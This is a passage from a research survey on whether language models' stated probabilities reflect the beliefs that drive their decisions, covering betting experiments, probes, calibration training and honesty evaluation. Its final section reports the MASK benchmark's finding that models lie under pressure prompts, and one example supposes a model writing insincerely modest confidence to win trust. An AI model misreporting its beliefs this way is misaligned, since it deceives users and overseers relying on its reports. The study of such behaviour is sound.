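Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by treating a model's belief as a hidden quantity that no single answer reveals exactly. They took 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player is a werewolf in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. Each of nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 different prompts about every case.

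Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is: one for a number, one for a grade from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these is open, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve set the same four decision problems in three ways. The prompt may tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, say that a missed case costs twice as much as a needless test, or offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. For a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one, the expected gain at probability $p$ is $pr-(1-p)$, which is positive when

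$$p>\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With $r=2$ the threshold is 33.3%, so a model that maximizes the expected result should make the same choice all three times. The other values of $r$ were 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The statistical model assigns each case one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. The stated probability varies around $z$, following a beta distribution with mean $z$. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" is

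$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

Since $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ together determine the belief at which it happens. Without these restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour. The 16 answers are independent given $z$, so any dependence between them must come from the belief.

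Smolin and Wilder fitted the parameters on most of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values and is again 0.5 for guessing. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for the weaker models.

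In a harder test, the researchers fitted the statistical model without bets and then used it to predict bets, or fitted it on two domains and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest language models but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that each prompt has its own separate response.

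A researcher usually has one answer rather than sixteen, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the answers together. If all the answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%, of the concordance above 0.5. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak models, whose behaviour was also less predictable.

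These results are strong evidence that capable models' decisions match the probabilities they state, but the prompts may have made this match easier to achieve. All the prompts ask the model to reason before it answers, so a strong model can work out a probability without being asked for one and compare it with the threshold. If it does, the model is still predictable, but its bets are weaker evidence about decisions it makes without working out a probability.

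The model's reasoning also changes its belief. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then gave five probabilities after each line. About half of the variation in the probabilities for one case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. A model's belief about a patient therefore depends partly on its reasoning in that conversation, and may be different in another.

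### A 60% probability and a refused bet

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and then refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so the refusal seems to show that 60% was not the model's real estimate. Smolin and Wilder use this example to separate the question of whether a belief predicts the model's behaviour from the question of whether the behaviour fits the stated numbers when they are taken literally.

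Suppose the model switches to accepting this bet at a belief of 70%, with $\beta=4$. The formula above gives an acceptance rate of 15% when $z$ is 60% and 90% when $z$ is 80%. An observer who has seen a few such bets can predict the next one well, even though the model should switch at 33.3%.

The switch could appear too high because of how the model decides or because of the probabilities it reports. The stated probability sets the scale of $z$, so a model that wrote inflated probabilities and then bet sensibly on lower ones would produce the same result. Comparing the three kinds of prompt helps distinguish these explanations. If the model switches at 70% whether it faces a bet, a stated threshold or a pair of costs, an inflated report is the simplest explanation. If its switching point is high only for bets, it is treating bets differently. Smolin and Wilder found the second pattern in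 many weaker models, which often switched at a higher probability for bets than for equivalent decisions. They note that this could be ordinary risk aversion. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

A model's reported probabilities can rank cases in the same order as its decisions do, yet differ from the probabilities it acts on. Suppose a model reports 90%, 80% and 70% for three patients but acts as though the probabilities were 60%, 40% and 20%. If the rule is to screen patients whose probability is above 33.3%, the model screens the first two, although applying the rule to its reports would mean screening all three. The concordance between reports and decisions is still perfect, because both patients it screens have higher reported probabilities than the one it doesn't. A user can rely on such reports to decide which patient to see first, but not to decide whether a patient's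 probability is above a fixed threshold.

### Stakes and the option not to answer

Other tests of behaviour also separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but give a poor measure of how likely each answer is to be right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, models staked an invented currency on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with tiny bets were much less reliable. The size of the bet indicated confidence, but converting it into a probability requires a record of past bets.

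Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options. They measured confidence both by the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve its calibration, and by a separate rating from the model on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer, which GPT-4o chose 57% of the time. Its token probability in the first round predicted whether it would decline much better than the difficulty of the question did, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. That figure partly reflects the prompt, which said that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

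In a later round, the prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a threshold $T$. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when

$$T=1.80\,c-97.6,$$

with $T$ and its confidence $c$ both in percent. A model that followed the instruction literally would have $T=c$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already declining half the time when the threshold was only 46%. It did use its confidence, and it did respond to the threshold, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. The value of $c$ is the researchers' rescaled token probability, however, and the model may have been comparing the threshold with some other number.

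There is some evidence that a second measure of confidence affects a model's decisions. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and confidence ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. This was true of the ratings even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Smolin and Wilder needed only one measure to account for their models' decisions, but their 16 prompts did not include a token probability, and their models reasoned before answering, whereas GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit. Two kinds of confidence may therefore govern quick answers from older models, even if one is enough for newer models that reason first.

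*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes related work in which models' actions often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. This happened when they bet on prediction markets, when they decided whether to use a tool, and when a user challenged them.

### What a bettor could extract

Bets can also expose probabilities that contradict each other, as the Dutch books against stock forecasts did. Andrews and Sarkar based that test on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit. Andrews had proposed using the theorem to evaluate language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if not. A bettor chooses stakes $b_i$, with negative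 stakes for bets against an event, to maximise the profit in the worst outcome:

$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, had some larger lapses. The guaranteed profit averaged only about 21 cents per 100 dollars of bets, measured by their payouts, but it was at least a dollar in 6 of the 100 stock-day combinations. Rounding could account for at most half a cent.

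The profit rises when the questions also link two stocks or several days. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models answering in separate conversations often gave probabilities that did not total 100% across all possible outcomes, gave a broader event a lower probability than a narrower one within it, and gave different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that the profit against GPT-OSS-120B almost vanished when they asked for all 14 probabilities at once.

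Coherence within one reply shows that a model can make its numbers consistent when they appear together, but not that it uses the same distribution across conversations. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, so its contradictions are mostly stable responses to different questions rather than random variation. Irrelevant remarks add to these contradictions, and one of the most damaging was a note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". If such a note moves the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70%, their total moves towards 140%.

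### Coherent and still wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. No set of bets against this forecaster can guarantee a profit, although almost any bet would in practice be profitable. Across their 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, but the theorem does not imply this.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that the reverse is also possible. In a weather version of its example, it rains on half of all days. When asked for the probability of rain, a model answers 100% on every day that turns out rainy and 0% on every day that turns out dry. When asked for the probability that it will stay dry, the model always answers 50%. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 150% on rainy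 days and 50% on dry days, instead of 100%.

Calibration requires a model's probabilities to be coherent only on average, but probabilities that are incoherent on average reveal miscalibration even when nobody knows the true answers. Kato cites an audit in which Jev, the commercial decision service, rated three mutually exclusive labels. Its probabilities for them added up to 114% on average, so, as with multiple-choice options rated one at a time, they must have been too high by at least 14 points in total. Using a more refined version of this argument, Kato proved a calibration error of between 3 and 19 percentage points in seven tests of four systems. A result of zero would not have shown that a system was calibrated, because this method can't detect an error that affects all the answers consistently.

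A model's decisions can also match its reported confidence when that confidence is inaccurate. A model that states 95% and bets as if it were 95% sure is consistent, even if it is right only 70% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' reported probabilities were consistent with each other. They checked whether the probability of an illness equalled the average of the probabilities after each possible further finding, weighted by how likely each finding was. Models whose decisions matched their reports well did not necessarily do well on this check.

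### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

Even a coherent, calibrated probability leaves something out. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unknown coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both put 50% on heads. If they start by treating every bias as equally likely, their probability after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Both people give heads a 50% probability, but seeing one more head would raise the first person's probability to 60% and the second's to 51%. For a single bet now, only the 50% matters. But if both can watch another toss before deciding on a bet that is profitable only when the probability of heads is above 55%, the toss could change the first person's decision and not the second's. Their 90% intervals for the coin's bias also differ, at 14% to 86% for the first and about 37% to 63% for the second.

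Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current probability the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the weight. To measure weight in a model, they supply old evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$, and fit

$$p_{\text{new}}=c+a\pi+S\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here $a$ is the influence of the old evidence, $S$ is the influence of the new evidence, and $c$ is a constant. For the ideal observer above, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give $a=64/82$ and $S=16/82$. The ratio $a/S$ is 4, so the weight is $16\times4=64$, which equals the number of old tosses.

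The researchers showed the models the same 64 tosses either as a full record ("HTHH...") or as counts, and asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. All four weights should be 64. The table shows four of the nine open models they tested.

| Model | Next hundred: record | Next hundred: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
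|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models answered without reasoning first, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. When three of the models did reason, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses. They then gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations came as a summary or as a record. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record. Li and colleagues infer that the models keep no count of their evidence and reconstruct its weight from the text each time.

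In small models, the measured degree of belief depends on how the researcher elicits it. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a record of 64 tosses, its token probability for heads followed the share of heads (slope 0.74), but its stated estimate for the next hundred tosses barely changed (slope 0.02). When the prompt instead quoted someone's estimate of the probability, the model's stated estimate followed the quoted one, but its token probability did not (slope 0.01). Such a model has at best a separate degree of belief for each format, and neither is clearly its real one.

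Coin tosses are an artificial case, but *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for facts about cities, medicines and words. It measured a belief's stability, meaning how well the belief holds up across the model's related beliefs. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than stable ones with the same probability when a user repeatedly challenged them. One probability may therefore be enough to predict a capable model's next decision, as Smolin and Wilder found, but not enough to predict what the model will think after an argument or new evidence.

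Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief also concerns a single yes-or-no question, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a model's intervals are too narrow. Bets could provide some. A researcher could offer the model a bet that wins 19 points if the lighthouse is under a certain height and loses one point otherwise. A consistent model accepts once it thinks the probability is above 5%, so the lowest height at which it accepts is its 5th percentile, about 84 feet in the lighthouse example. The same bet on heights above a limit gives the 95th percentile, about 116 feet. If the model then wrote 95 to 105 feet as its 90% interval, that would be far narrower than the 84 to 116 feet implied by its bets. The comparison would be fair only for models that follow betting odds correctly on simpler questions, which for now means the strongest ones.

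## Evidence from inside the model and from training

Bets and refusals to answer show which probabilities a model acts on, but not how it arrives at them. Researchers with access to the network can look for uncertainty in the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also train a model to report calibrated confidence in one format and test whether its reports in other formats improve.

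### Where a stated confidence forms

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read information from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is right. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. They can remove a signal (ablation), usually by replacing the activations at one position with an average over many questions, or add a pattern associated with, say, high confidence (steering).

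Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all of these methods, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then, on a new line, asked it to grade its confidence on a ten-grade scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The model might work out its confidence only at the end of the prompt, when it has to reply, or it might do so earlier, at the line break after the answer. At the line break it has no access to the request for a grade, because it can't look ahead.

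The interventions suggest that the line break carries information the model uses to grade its confidence. Steering there raised or lowered the grade, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the end of the prompt worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering the token just after the line break had no effect. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, confidence fell to the lowest grade, and restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly reversed the drop. Ablating the line break partly disrupted the grades. When the researchers replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence question with those of a low-confidence one, the grade fell, although the text of the question and answer did not change.

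They also cut the connections from the end of the prompt to the question and answer, which changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the connection from the end of the prompt to the line break changed up to 21%. The same cut had no effect in the original prompt, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. The line break is therefore important for carrying the information, but other positions can carry it too. The prompt also begins by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, which may hint that a judgment is coming, so the same signal might not form in an ordinary conversation.

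The study also tested whether stated confidence only reports the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the grade. Stated and token confidence can thus disagree because they come from partly different computations, so confidence would vary with the format even if the model were not misreporting a single belief. Despite drawing on additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

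Kumaran and colleagues found much the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model, on mathematics and exam questions, and in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers. But ablating the line break had little effect in Magistral, apparently because its reasoning contained other copies of the information.

### What a successful probe shows

Some researchers argue that models already contain well-calibrated confidence estimates but don't report them accurately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same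 direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it states.

Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still produce correlated outputs. Suppose a room has two thermometers that always agree to within a degree. If one probe uses only the first thermometer and another uses only the second, their weights are orthogonal, but their outputs rise and fall together. Orthogonal weights alone are therefore not enough to show that stated confidence does not use the accuracy signal, and the probes' outputs must be compared too.

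Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions when the model only had to rate its confidence (cosine 0.26), but in opposing directions when it also had to solve the problem (−0.63). They call this "reasoning contamination". But their method takes the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the reversal seems to come from asking the model to do both tasks.

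Steering shows that the confidence direction controls the confidence a model states. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a direction taken from the base model moved average stated confidence from 88% down to 11%, or up to 96%. When Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

Part of any calibration improvement from a probe comes from its training labels. Researchers train an accuracy probe on answers marked right or wrong, so it learns the right general level of confidence, as a correction curve does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe of a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. A curve fitted to the stated probabilities could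 correct this overconfidence without access to the model's internals.

An improvement in ranking is better evidence, because applying a rising curve to the stated confidence cannot produce it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual recall and logic, with a smaller advantage in mathematics. So the activations hold information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

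That information may reflect the subject of the question rather than the model's own uncertainty. Activations also encode what a question is about, so a probe could learn that the model tends to fail on certain topics, such as minor lighthouses. A useful control would be to train a second probe to predict the first model's errors from a different model's activations on the same questions and answers. If the second probe did just as well, both probes would be measuring the difficulty of the questions.

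### The spread of a model's own numbers

A probe can also predict the range of a model's answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers and had it produce the next number 100 times. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the input, before the model had written any digit, to predict seven percentiles of those 100 samples. On new artificial sequences of the same kinds, the probe's 90% ranges contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples.

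This coverage measures how often the range contains the model's own answers, not how often it contains the truth. Suppose a model estimates the height of a lighthouse many times, and its answers have a mean of 100 feet and a standard deviation of 5. A perfect probe gives a 90% range of 92 to 108 feet, which contains 90% of the model's further answers. But suppose that over many such lighthouses, the true heights have a standard deviation of 15 feet around the model's mean. The range extends only 0.55 of those standard deviations to each side, so it contains just 42% of the true heights, and the model is badly overprecise even though the probe predicts its answers perfectly.

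How well the probe predicts the model's samples depends on how familiar the data is. A probe trained on a mixture of real series reached 88.5% coverage on other sequences from the same collections. Coverage fell to 82.1% on new collections, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial sequences. Sampling also excluded the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each step, so the samples were probably less spread out than the model's full distribution.

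The method could still help explain why the intervals that models write are too narrow. Piskorz and colleagues did not ask for written intervals, but a researcher could ask the same model to write a 90% interval for the next number and check whether that interval is narrower than the probe's range.

### What post-training does to calibration

After learning to continue text, a model goes through post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give better answers. The best-known evidence that this harms calibration is OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites for the finding that instruction tuning and training on human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The same paper notes that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Sanz-Guerrero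 and colleagues cite later work that attributes poor calibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured Mistral and Llama models at each stage of training. The models learned first from example responses, then from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check. The probabilities of the first answer token became more concentrated at every stage, and the number of confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7. However, the number of confident errors can rise just because every probability moves closer to 100%. In the lighthouse calculation, a reward for correct answers raised a token probability from 69% to 99% without any change in the evidence.

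Training can also make a model's stated confidence less calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only. The ECE of its stated confidence fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.344 to 0.315, but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general questions, so the model remained poorly calibrated on both.

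### Training the number directly

A simple remedy is to score the confidence itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then look at the probability $q_i$ it gives to each number $i$ from 0 to 100 that it might write as its confidence. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the penalty is

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

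The penalty is the Brier penalty averaged over the numbers the model might write. If the answer is wrong and the model puts 80% on writing "90" and 20% on writing "20", the penalty is $0.8\times0.81+0.2\times0.04$, or 0.656. Moving probability from "90" to "20" reduces it. Li and colleagues prove that this average also rewards honest reports. The training therefore needs only answers marked right or wrong, not a target confidence for each.

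They trained three models on about 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. The model produces several attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For an answer with stated confidence $c$, a method called RLCR gives the reward

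$$R=y-(c-y)^2.$$

The subtracted term is again the Brier penalty, so reporting confidence honestly still maximizes the expected reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for an honest report is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that, before this training, their models nearly always wrote one of a few high numbers, with fewer than 5% of responses below 50% confidence. This is an obstacle because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model writes "95" 99% of the time and "50" the rest. Training then pushes the model towards "50" only about a twenty-fifth as strongly as it would if the model wrote each number half the time.

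Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set a target confidence for each answer by averaging the share of the 50 that are right with a score for that answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 70% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 85% and the wrong ones get 35%. The training set has the same number of examples for each target, so the model practises giving low numbers as often as high ones. It learns to state its confidence from all the answers, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

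The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. All the training used mathematics.

| Further training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
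| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues tested four other calibration rewards and found that starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for each. Used alone, CalibSFT raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model nearly always solves. The model had learned to spread its confidence scores over the whole scale, as in the balanced training set, even where high confidence was justified. On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT lowered ECE but made the ranking worse, which suggests that much of the improvement came from lowering average confidence, which had been far too high.

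### Uncovered or newly taught

Training may have taught the model to report uncertainty it already had, or it may have taught the model to assign confidence numbers by question type, such as 40 for competition problems. Either would improve calibration on questions like those in the training set, so only transfer beyond such questions can distinguish the two explanations.

Results on new subject matter are mixed. Training Llama on HotpotQA raised its AUROC on GSM8K from 0.503 to 0.701, practically the same as training on GSM8K itself. A list of trivia topics could hardly help a model tell which arithmetic answers are right, so this result favours uncovering. But training on GSM8K left AUROC on TriviaQA at about 0.60 and lowered it on HotpotQA from 0.688 to 0.655. ECE still fell by about half on both, because the model had learned to give lower confidence numbers without getting better at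 telling which trivia answers were likely to be wrong.

Li and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only a linear layer that turns its final activations into a confidence. The layer achieved about three quarters of the average AUROC improvement from full training, so most of the useful information was already in the network. However, the layer is a probe, and could be using the difficulty of the question.

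Llama's ratings of another model's answers suggest that difficulty explains some of the gain. After training on GPT-4o's answers, Llama rated them more accurately than GPT-4o did, with an ECE of 0.097 against 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have learned to judge the questions and answers from their text. Better calibration therefore doesn't require access to the answering model's internal state.

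Transfer between formats is the most direct test of whether they all express the same belief. When Li and colleagues asked their trained Llama for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model. The prompt defined "high" as 66% to 100%, though, so the model could have chosen a percentage and translated it. With a looser prompt, the model expressed its uncertainty in its own words, which GPT-4o converted to numbers. Training raised the AUROC of these numbers from 0.624 to 0.682 and lowered ECE from 0.191 to 0.148. This is better evidence of transfer, but in both formats the model is still stating its confidence in an answer it has just given.

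Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improves confidence estimates from token probabilities and repeated samples. On mathematics, using CalibSFT before RLCR instead of RLCR alone lowered ECE from 0.150 to 0.101 for the token-probability estimate and from 0.176 to 0.097 for the sampling estimate. But both estimates are built from the stated confidence that the training improved, so they provide little evidence of transfer to an independent format. The first uses the token probabilities of the first digit of the stated confidence, not those of the answer. The second finds the most common answer and averages the confidences stated with it. A separate experiment with percentages, digits and words trained the model on each format before testing it on that format, so it did not test transfer either.

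Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) ran the clearest test in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B either to state a confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. To set the training targets, they measured how often each model's sampled answers agreed and converted each level of agreement to the accuracy observed at that level. On GSM8K, the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.04. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 gets at most a quarter of the problems right, so lowering all its stated confidences would have removed most of that error. AUROC also rose from 0.53 to 0.76, which shows that the model got better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

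Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to state its confidence as a number did not reliably improve its choices between questions, and training it on those choices did not reliably improve its stated confidence. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains. If both replies drew on a single internal confidence signal, and training made that signal more accurate, training on one task should have improved the other. But training might change only how the model turns the signal into a number, which would not affect its choices between questions. The lack of reliable transfer is therefore evidence against a general improvement in self-assessment, but not against a shared signal. Steyvers and colleagues call for tests on more models and tasks.

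None of these transfer tests includes numeric intervals. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) has the nearest result. It trained 12 models to draw samples from mathematical distributions. The models became better at sampling from distributions they had not seen in training, including in natural-language tasks. Matching a given distribution is a different skill from judging one's uncertainty about a fact, but giving an interval may depend on both.

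A direct test would train a model to give the probability that a quantity lies below a threshold, such as 105 feet for the lighthouse, and then ask it for 90% intervals for new quantities. If the intervals widened to match the model's new threshold probabilities, the natural explanation would be that both kinds of answer draw on a shared belief. If they stayed narrow, the researcher could then train the model on intervals and count the examples it needed to reach 90% coverage. If it needed far fewer than a model without the threshold training, that would still point to a shared signal, even though the model had to learn separately how to write an interval.

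## What an honesty evaluation can conclude from a confidence report

Suppose a model writes that it is 95% sure a lighthouse is under 105 feet. If the lighthouse is taller, the model is wrong. If it gives many answers at 95% confidence and only 70% are right, it is miscalibrated. It is dishonest only if it holds some other degree of belief, say 69%, and writes 95% to mislead the reader about its confidence.

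Let $r$ be the average confidence a model reports, $b$ the average belief behind those reports, and $f$ the share of its answers that are right. Then

$$r-f=(r-b)+(b-f).$$

The first term on the right is the misreporting, and the second is the error in the belief itself. Calibration studies measure only the left side, and no amount of data on $r$ and $f$ will separate the two terms. Separating them requires a measure of belief that does not come from the report under test.

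The two terms can also cancel. Suppose a model bets as if it were 95% sure of each of 100 answers, gets 69 right, and has learned to write "69%" each time because readers trust modest numbers. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but none is sincere. An honest model with the same beliefs would write "95%" and fail the calibration test.

### One belief, two verdicts

A model with honest and accurate beliefs can also pass in one format and fail in another. Suppose a model estimates the heights of many lighthouses. Its belief about each height is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 feet, and the true heights vary around its estimates by exactly that much. An evaluator asks whether each lighthouse is shorter than a threshold that happens to be 5 feet above the model's estimate, then asks for a 90% interval. The evaluator fails any model whose confidence exceeds its success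 rate by more than 10 percentage points.

| Format | Confidence | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of "below" | 69% | 69% | Pass |
| Token probability of "below" | 99% | 69% | Fail |
| 90% interval, given as the estimate plus or minus 10 feet | 90% | 68% | Fail |

The token probability is high because the model always gives the likelier answer. The interval is narrow because the model gives the sort of range people use in conversation. Both failures come from how the model turns a belief into words, and neither involves concealing anything. Even a model that answers coherently in every format can look calibrated on thresholds and overconfident on intervals if its belief is too narrow, because the same error lowers its score more on intervals.

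### Statements under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues make the best-known attempt to measure belief separately. They object that developers often present factual accuracy as honesty, which makes a model look more honest whenever it learns more facts. They define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true.

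Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions. A second model converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having "no belief" and its reply cannot count as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

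Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases.

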